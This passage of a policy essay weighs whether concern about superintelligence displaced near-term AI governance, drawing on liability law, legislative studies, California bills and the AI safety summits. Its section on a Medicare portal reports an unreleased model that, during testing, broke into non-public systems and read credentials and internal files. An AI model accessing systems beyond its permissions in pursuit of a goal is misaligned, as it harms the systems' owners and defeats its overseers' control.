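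Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued that ethicists should pay more attention to ordinary driving. Engineers must decide, for example, how fast a car should approach a crossing when a parked van blocks the view, and when it may turn across oncoming traffic. These choices rarely look like dilemmas, but each one applies to every car in the fleet. A slightly higher speed near crossings would save each passenger a few seconds but could kill people over millions of trips.

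In March 2018, seven months before the Moral Machine results appeared, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car, and the crash did not involve a moral dilemma. Moral Machine participants judged whether a car should be less willing to spare people who cross illegally. According to the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, Uber's software had not allowed for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car while Uber's software was driving.

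Elish treats the crash as a likely moral crumple zone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and prosecutors later cleared the company of criminal liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, since the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop watching an automatic system.

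Members of the Moral Machine team later studied blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about crashes in which a person and a car shared control. When both had made an error, participants blamed the car less than the person. This is evidence for Elish's idea, and it fits poorly with the fear that people will blame the machine and forget the humans. The study also shows that interest in dilemmas did not stop these researchers from studying responsibility. Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on both studies, was lead author on the European Commission report that distinguished the five responsibility gaps.

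Germany offers a better test, because it considered the dilemmas and then wrote a law. Its transport ministry appointed an ethics commission in 2016, and the commission published twenty rules the following year. It held that human life takes priority over animals and property, and that a car must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. It accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but thought that nobody could standardise a genuine choice between one life and another in advance. Other rules were closer to Himmelreich's concerns. Regulators should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, responsibility should shift from the motorist to manufacturers and operators, and the car should record who was in control.

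Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving deals with the trolley problem in part of one section, which adopts the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. The rest of the law covers supervision, maintenance and evidence. A named person must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely, the owner must maintain and insure it, the manufacturer must show that it can withstand hacking, and the vehicle must store data about its journeys.

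Britain went further in protecting the person in the driving seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that person cannot normally be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, and the company behind the self-driving system is responsible for it instead. Such a rule would help an owner whose car the government had approved to drive without being watched, but it might not have helped the Uber driver in Arizona, whose job was to watch an experimental system.

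Dilemmas may still have drawn some attention from other problems. Without them, Germany's commission might have said more about speed near crossings, and journalists might have asked Uber harder questions before March 2018. But the two countries' laws still addressed who is responsible for the car, despite the popular interest in whom it should spare.

### Electronic persons and European liability law

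A law that made the machine itself liable would threaten human responsibility more directly. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to propose rules on liability for robots. It wanted the Commission to study options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register of robots, and a special legal status under which the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. In the same resolution, Parliament said that responsibility must lie with a human for the time being.

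Companies have legal personality without having minds, and Formosa and Ryan report that some scholars would extend it to artificial moral agents on that basis. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* objects that a theory under which robots count as moral agents may be useful within machine ethics without giving anyone a practical reason to create such agents. A practical objection is that a robot has no money of its own. In *Of, For, and By the People*, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warned that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability and leave victims with nobody worth suing. Bryson and Kime had made a related point years earlier, tracing the dangers of AI to the people who control it.

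In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability for a robot that learns. They also thought the proposal overrated what robots could do, which they blamed on science fiction and sensational press announcements.

Air Canada later made an argument much like the one they feared. Its chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. Medsker and Virmani write that the airline told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the airline was not responsible for it. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt C$812. He had a small, clear loss and an obvious defendant, which many people harmed by software do not have.

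The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Its expert group concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or organisations could answer for any harm, and the Parliament itself took the same view in 2020. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. A revised Product Liability Directive would update a 1985 law under which manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. An AI Liability Directive would help people who had to prove fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

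The European Union adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The elevator company in Matthias's example could therefore no longer excuse itself on the grounds that the elevator had taught itself, but the directive does not count a missed meeting as damage.

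The directive would not cover a lost welfare benefit either, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The family wrongly refused by the welfare office would have to rely on other national law. The AI Liability Directive would have covered some of these harms, and the Commission had given discrimination by recruitment software as an example. Its withdrawal therefore hurt the people whom critics of the focus on superintelligence most often say they want to protect.

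The dates give little support to the idea that the argument about electronic personhood delayed the Commission's proposals, which came five and a half years after the Parliament's request. The Commission was already consulting on the old Product Liability Directive in January 2017, a month before the Parliament voted, and its experts rejected electronic personhood well before anyone drafted the new directives. The Commission's decision to propose its general rules on AI first, in 2021, is a more likely cause of the delay. By the time the AI Liability Directive failed, electronic personhood had not been a serious option for years, and the main objections to the directive were that it was premature or duplicated other rules.

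The evidence that personhood prompted the reform is not much stronger, because the Commission had started work on the reform before the vote. But the Parliament put personhood and ordinary liability in the same resolution, and the idea of personhood drew press coverage to a request for insurance rules that might otherwise have received none. The experts who attacked electronic personhood also drew attention to manufacturers' responsibility. On balance, the debate probably helped liability reform a little, and it is hard to find a proposal that it displaced.

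### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent caused a dispute about who should be held responsible for its actions. OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it took unauthorised steps and entered non-public parts of a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that it ran commands, read internal files, credentials and statistics, and saved its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient's records.

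KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says the agent "went 'rogue'", as many people would. The phrase is accurate in that nobody had told the agent to break in, but it makes the agent the subject of the story and leaves out the company that gave it the task and an internet connection.

Reports of the parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October are mostly about OpenAI rather than the agent, which suggests that the critics' mechanism is not strong. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the agent entered the portal on 18 June, OpenAI learned of this in August, and the company told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly listed email address. Committee members wanted to know why the company had not gone straight to ministers. The chair, Jo Briskey, called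 the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and explained that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. His account is perhaps the case's best evidence for the critics' view, although it concerns the company rather than the public. Staff seem to have treated the breach as a malfunction to investigate, when OpenAI also owed the Australian government an explanation. Kwon said that the company now notifies those affected before it has all the facts, and that it monitors models in real time during tests. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

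Assigning responsibility for the delay does not require a theory of machine agency. OpenAI may have been unable to predict that a question about skin medicines would lead to a break-in, so Matthias would have some reason to see a responsibility gap in what the agent did on 18 June. There is no such gap in what happened afterwards, because people at OpenAI decided when to write and to whom. People had also decided what the model could reach on the internet and how closely to watch it, and nobody at the company noticed the break-in for weeks.

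Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, since other people may use agents to break in deliberately. But it shifts part of the burden to the victims, and a government would want to decide how much they should bear before accepting the advice as a solution.

The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. Such a duty would help close what the European report called an accountability gap, because a company would have to explain what its agent had done. The government is also examining whether the breach was illegal, but punishment may be harder to secure than an explanation, because Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised.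 The agent is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access.

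## Effects on legislation and executive action

A legislature's leaders can take up only a few subjects at a time, so one AI agenda should displace another most easily in lawmaking. Yet there is little sign that attention to superintelligence has so far kept any near-term AI laws from passing, even after the alarm of autumn 2026. Legislators have long given present harms less detailed attention than economic growth, including in places where nobody mentioned superintelligence.

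### How AI issues reach lawmakers

If legislators responded to dramatic stories more than to evidence, warnings about superintelligence would have an advantage over audits of benefits software. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how American state legislators respond to stories and to expert information. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, in late 2021 according to their account on The Living Library. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. Each email also presented AI either as a technological competition or as an ethical problem. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further resources and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

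Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent, and Schiff and Schiff treated the two as equally effective. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true of both parties.

An advocate with a good account of one family's lost benefits could therefore probably get a legislator's attention. But the experiment can't show whether offices would choose ethics or competition if both needed the same hour of a committee's time, because each email used only one framing and a click takes a few seconds. The experiment also didn't test a superintelligence framing.

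Politicians may also take up whatever the public is talking about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared roughly 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, from 2017 to 2019. He identified the tweets that discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether changes in what the public discussed predicted later changes in what Congress discussed. Public attention to AI in general and to its economic side predicted congressional attention, but public attention to ethics did not.

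Schiff warns that this kind of timing can only hint at causes. But if the pattern still holds, public discussion of ethics has little influence on Congress, and a fall in tweets about biased software would matter less than critics fear. Ethics came up in 28 per cent of AI tweets by members of Congress, against 5 per cent of the public's, so members seem to have become interested in it through sources other than the public, perhaps researchers and campaigners.

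Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, studied 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and found that broad statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. Most of the events and statistics in the documents concerned economic growth or rivalry with other countries. The proposals were mostly for research funding, military needs, access to data and a larger skilled workforce. Officials often justified even privacy and transparency as ways to make consumers trust AI enough to adopt it, and they paid somewhat less attention to fairness, inequality and human rights.

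Schiff suggests that concerns that seem to have a technical fix, such as privacy, are easier to turn into policy than those that would require wider social change. Whatever the reason, officials were already failing to turn ethical concerns into policy years before the 2023 public alarm about extinction, so that alarm can't have started the failure.

### What legislators discuss

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that industry witnesses and senators both believed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the national interest by developing it. In her view, these beliefs sidelined present harms, partly by making them seem acceptable in exchange for future cures and discoveries. She reports that ten of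 sixteen participants came from industry, but she also counts 21 witnesses, so the exact proportion is unclear.

Superintelligence came up in the hearings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, but he also said that development wouldn't be paused because companies were in a gold rush. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present concerns. Leach chose representative passages and did not measure how long senators spent on each subject, so her study can't show that superintelligence took time from discrimination or privacy. It gives better evidence that optimism about AI took time from those subjects.

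A much larger study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg 2026), did measure how much legislators said about one present concern, AI and work. It covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, a period that includes the first public alarm about extinction. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent. Among those speeches, the share about work, including surveillance and automated management as well as job losses, rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Speeches on AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

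Parliamentary time is limited, so work's rising share is a real gain. Chueri and Törnberg cannot rule out that work would have gained more without the warnings about extinction, because they did not count speeches about superintelligence and cannot separate the effect of such talk from that of better chatbots. But work is a present concern, and attention to it clearly grew in parliaments while those warnings were spreading.

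The study also used a language model to classify what speakers wanted governments to do about AI and work, and checked the results against human coders. Investment and adoption made up 55.2 per cent of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent, training 20.6 per cent and compensation for workers 2.3 per cent. Parties of the right, including the radical right, mostly described AI as an opportunity, while the radical left mostly described it as a threat. Governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition parties did. In parliament, enthusiasm for AI seems to be a bigger obstacle than fear of it to protecting employees managed by software.

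AI committees in American state governments ignored the control problem, which makes them a useful comparison. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined reports from the 18 state committees that had published one. They compared the risks in these reports with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
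|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The comparison is uneven, since researchers wrote those documents to classify risks and the committees had other aims. Still, these reports mentioned present harms often but briefly. They should have discussed them thoroughly if superintelligence were the main thing keeping those harms off the agenda. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points each for how fully it discussed AI's benefits and risks in a sector. On government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 out of 36 for benefits and 21 out of 36 for risks. On agriculture, they mentioned no risks.

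The committees' recommendations were often vague. Vermont's committee advised against new state regulation, and others mainly asked for more study or another committee. Eleven of the 18 committees listed economic growth among their aims, and industry was well represented among the people they consulted. In New Jersey, 19 of 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. The growth aims and industry's presence are more likely reasons why the committees gave little attention to wrongful decisions than concern about superintelligence, which none of the reports discussed.

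### One executive order for both agendas

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is probably the clearest American case of the two agendas advancing together. It required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their most powerful models. It also told the Department of Health and Human Services to plan how states should use automated systems in public benefits. The department published the plan in April 2024, and it had to cover notice to claimants, checks for unjust refusals and appeals to a human reviewer.

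It is hard to know how much the alarm about extinction that spring contributed to the benefits provisions. The White House had proposed similar protections in its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and in February 2023 Biden had ordered agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Officials may therefore have used an opportunity created partly by fear of more powerful models to advance protections they already favored. But Biden was already concerned about discrimination and might have acted on benefits anyway.

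President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, his administration described Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. This objection applied to both agendas, but the near-term rules fared slightly better. In guidance issued that April, the White House still told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems and keep people overseeing them, while companies no longer had to report tests on their most powerful models.

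### California's bills

California is a better place to look for displacement because its legislature has voted on both kinds of bill in the same sessions. Some bills dealt with *frontier* models, the most capable at any given time, and others with deepfakes, chatbots, health insurance or employment.

| Bill | Subject | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Vetoed |
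| AB 2839 (2024) | Deepfakes in elections | Signed |
| SB 1120 (2024) | Doctors, not software alone, must decide to refuse insured care | Signed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports for frontier models | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Signed |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions about workers | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (2026) | Human involvement in automated discipline and dismissal | Signed |
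| SB 1119 (2026) | Children's safety with companion chatbots | Signed |

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier bill, and signed several near-term ones. In 2025 he signed a weaker frontier bill and vetoed the employment bill. The 2025 decisions look a little like a trade, although he objected that the employment bill was too broad and would burden employers, and he signed a successor in 2026. His reasons for vetoing SB 1047 resembled the distraction argument. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

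The bill most likely to have been crowded out is California's AB 2930, which never reached the governor. It would have required impact assessments to prevent discrimination by software that makes important decisions about people. In the last week of August 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047 after months of national publicity, while the sponsor of AB 2930 gave up on a final vote. A similar bill stalled in 2025, the year SB 53 passed.

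Industry opposition explains the failure of AB 2930 at least as well as competition with SB 1047 for attention does. Business groups had lobbied hard against AB 2930, and its supporters had already narrowed it to cover only employment. Legislators did not have to choose between the two bills, since California passes around a thousand a year, though campaigners and journalists who were busy with SB 1047 might otherwise have helped AB 2930.

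### Counting state laws

The number of state AI laws has grown so quickly that the total offers little evidence of displacement. Migineishvili and colleagues report that it rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, at least 25 states considered AI bills in 2023, at least 45 in 2024, and all 50 in 2025, when 38 states adopted around 100 measures.

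Those totals combine laws on different subjects, so a breakdown by subject would be more informative. The two prominent frontier laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were a small fraction of that year's measures. Two laws can't have displaced many others, but the campaigns for them could have drawn staff and publicity away from bills that then failed. A count of enacted laws would not show this, so a researcher would have to follow each failed bill and find out why its supporters gave up.

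The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and his colleagues examined votes as well as laws in their study of state AI policy. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, he said they had identified 181 state AI bills, but their data ended in 2022. They found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. An economic downturn may therefore take more legislative time from AI as a whole than one AI issue takes from another.

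### The alarm of autumn 2026

Interest in superintelligence rose so suddenly in September 2026 that the following months are something like a natural experiment. If this interest crowds out near-term governance, bills on AI systems already in use should have stalled while bills on frontier AI advanced.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that three events put the subject on the agenda: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic went viral, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. By mid-September Congress already had dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

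On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

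Sanders's record could support either side of the crowding-out debate. Chueri and Törnberg note that in October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and that a few months later he proposed a moratorium on new data centres. By September 2026 he wanted candidates to discuss a ban on superintelligence, saying they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). His attention may have moved from jobs to extinction, or he may have been adding reasons to a campaign against the same companies, since a pause would also delay any effects their next systems might have on jobs.

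Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two frontier AI safety bills, and the White House preferred a voluntary accord with AI companies. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* adds that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents.

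The FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, which the government could enforce without waiting for a law on superintelligence. State officials used similar powers. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas filed its own case nine days later, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Alarm about extinction does not explain all of this, since the Texas case also concerned risks to children. But officials were clearly still willing to act on products already in use.

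California enacted the most near-term AI legislation that autumn. Newsom signed 13 AI laws, and Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes some of them. Under these laws, employers must involve a person when they use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and must give detailed notice when AI leads to job losses. They may not use workplace surveillance tools to predict workers' emotions, except for safety. Developers of clinical decision tools must reduce known or predictable bias. In a separate package on children's safety, Newsom signed a law that requires independent audits of companion chatbots.

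| | Frontier models and superintelligence | AI in use and its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Congress: proposed or planned | Ban on superintelligence; compulsory shutdown controls; audits of frontier developers | Liability for hacking by AI agents; worker retraining; data centres' energy costs |
| Congress: enacted by mid-November | None of these | None of these |
| Federal executive | Super Intelligence Force; voluntary accord | Consumer protection investigation |
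| States | Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards | California's laws on employment, health care and chatbots; lawsuits over ChatGPT |

These results don't fit simple displacement, because the clearest legal gains were on near-term issues. But the California laws are weaker evidence against displacement than they seem. The state's legislature finishes its business at the end of August in even-numbered years, so its members had voted on these bills before the September alarm began, and only the governor's signature remained. An alarm in June, when committees were deciding which bills to advance, could have hurt the bills' chances more.

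The same delay affects evidence from other countries. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) records that in September, 20 governments and the European Union backed a call for control of frontier models, and Italy issued a decree on liability under the EU's AI Act. Officials must have been preparing the decree for months. Any displacement would first reduce the number of proposals started that autumn, and might not affect enacted law until 2027 or later.

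Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two issues, which many voters may have seen quite differently. The law firm says that voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the figure at about 33 and attributes the votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In these measures, voters legislated directly on the local effects of data centres rather than on extinction or wrongful decisions by AI.

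However, the agents' break-ins helped put both superintelligence and responsibility on the agenda. Crowell & Moring list two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Another bill would have the government write standards for organisations that use agents. These count as near-term governance, but none would do much for a family whose claim an ordinary ranking program had placed too low.

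The committees of the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, may provide a better test. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Democrats and outside groups want oversight of AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, of federal agencies' AI surveillance tools, and of Nvidia's chip sales to China. Congressional hearings on the chip sales, an issue that has little to do with either agenda, were already scheduled for December.

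Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. This may have helped near-term governance. If one panel handled every AI bill, a long fight over superintelligence could delay bills on other AI issues, whereas separate committees can work on benefits, employment and frontier models at the same time.

### Competitiveness as a rival explanation

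Fear of falling behind other countries may have hindered both agendas more than either has hindered the other. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules held back AI's expansion. The moratorium would have blocked both anti-discrimination laws and laws on catastrophic risk. AI safety advocates and civil-rights groups opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's law by name.

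In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI. It covered automated decisions on jobs, loans, housing and essential government services, and required businesses that developed or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite worrying about its effect on innovation. In August 2025, after lobbying by industry, legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. A state task force had also asked for a better definition of the decisions the law covered. The objections concerned cost, innovation and unclear terms, and superintelligence played no visible part in the delay.

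Party politics may also obstruct near-term AI legislation. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Colorado, Idaho and Illinois to find out what could make AI policy partisan after it had at first appeared bipartisan. A near-term bill that becomes identified with one party can fail in a state the other party controls, however much attention it gets.

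The European Union's experience is harder to interpret. Its AI Act classes software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It left in place the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk from the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. One could reasonably cite this as evidence of crowding out, because the EU gave welfare authorities more time to comply but not the developers of frontier models.

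But the European Commission gave other reasons for the delay. It said that it wanted to reduce the burden on European companies and that the technical standards for compliance were late. The standards were indeed late. The EU did not publish the reference to the first one until 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, ten weeks after the original deadline, and that standard covers only quality management. The duties on the most powerful models also affect a handful of companies, most of them American, so postponing those duties would have helped European business less. Competitiveness and slow preparation are together enough to explain the pattern, without attention to superintelligence as a cause.

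*Nature*'s 2023 editorial, however, argued that belief in all-powerful AI is part of what makes countries race to develop it. If so, competitiveness is not a completely separate explanation. The federal documents Schiff studied show that concern about rivals was shaping American AI policy by 2020, so the race could begin without the recent alarm. By autumn 2026 competitiveness and belief in superintelligence were harder to separate, because the administration had started to call advanced AI "super intelligence" while still opposing mandatory licences for new models.

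A frontier bill could also directly threaten near-term rules through federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it in November to override only state laws that were less strict, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. If Congress instead passed a frontier law that overrode state AI rules in general, California's employees could lose their new protection against automated dismissal.

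## Effects on summits, public institutes and technical standards

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a summit has room for only a few sessions and a public institute for a limited number of staff, so the officials who plan them have to leave topics out. The topics they omit usually get no team and no agreed method of testing, even if everyone involved would say in a survey that they matter. Displacement could therefore happen inside public institutions without showing up in surveys. It should also be easier to trace there, because governments publish programmes and remits, and sometimes drafts.

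Officials may leave out a harm because another body already deals with it or because companies lobbied against including it, so an omission does not prove that attention to superintelligence or machine ethics crowded it out.

### Three roundtables out of four

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the public statement on extinction. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide to the meeting, lists two main subjects: misuse of the most capable models, for example to help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organisers limited attendance to around 100 people.

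Participants spent the first day in eight roundtables, four of them about risks. The chairs' reports appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

| Roundtable on risk | One of the points reported |
|---|---|
| Misuse | GPT-4 and similar models made attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people |
| Unpredictable advances | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous |
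| Loss of control | Current models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones |
| Integration into society | Known models threatened democracy, civil rights and equality |

The first three subjects are closely associated with existential risk, so one session in four covered present harms. That count slightly overstates the imbalance, because "misuse" includes ordinary cyberattacks, which can do serious damage without endangering humanity. The fourth roundtable also produced some of the day's most practical advice. Its chair, Marietje Schaake, reported that governments should clarify how existing privacy and liability rules apply to AI, and should use public procurement to work out how they evaluate it. Both recommendations could help a welfare office, but the session was about frontier models, and a program that ranks benefit claims is usually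 much simpler.

The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or mass automation. They thought existing international processes and national policies were the best way to deal with these problems, and they did not want to duplicate that work. This makes some sense, because a pathogen designed with a model's help in one country could spread to every other, whereas a wrongful benefit decision falls under one country's law and usually harms people who live there.

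The argument depends on the domestic work getting done. The government had promised an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to prepare Britain's existing regulators, which were supposed to handle discrimination and most other present harms. The regulators also had their own budgets, so these sums aren't all the spending on each side, but ministers seem to have expected to need more new expertise at the institute than at the regulators.

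*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in which more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners objected to the summit two days before it opened. The signatories called it a "closed door event" and said it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people dismissed by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance. The summit did not go quite that far, since its fourth roundtable discussed models already in use.

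In Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". The Department for Work and Pensions was already using software for this. In February 2024 it assessed a program that chose which claims for advances of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, to check for fraud, and found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The government's argument about domestic policy would lead one to expect such an assessment, but the public learned of the disparities only that December, when the *Guardian* reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request.

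The focus on extinction probably did not deprive these claimants of a place at Bletchley. Without the alarm of spring 2023, Sunak might not have held a summit at all, and nothing suggests that he would have convened 100 people to discuss Universal Credit. The focus on extinction may even have drawn a little attention to existing harms. According to AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the summit put existential risk first but ended up provoking heated debate about existing harms. The organisations behind the open letter spoke at a separate forum in London the day before the summit began, and more people probably heard their case because there was a summit to criticise.

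### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Later hosts broadened the agenda. At Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, according to texts reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A larger group of ministers also endorsed privacy, accountability and human oversight.

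The Seoul ministers made more specific plans for severe risks than for inclusivity. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. They planned to develop thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, and expected their safety institutes to share test data. For inclusivity, they promised education, cooperation and respect for linguistic diversity, but no thresholds or tests. They mentioned welfare as one of the public services that AI could improve. Seoul covered a more balanced range of topics than Bletchley, but neither summit offered a method of detecting wrongful refusals.

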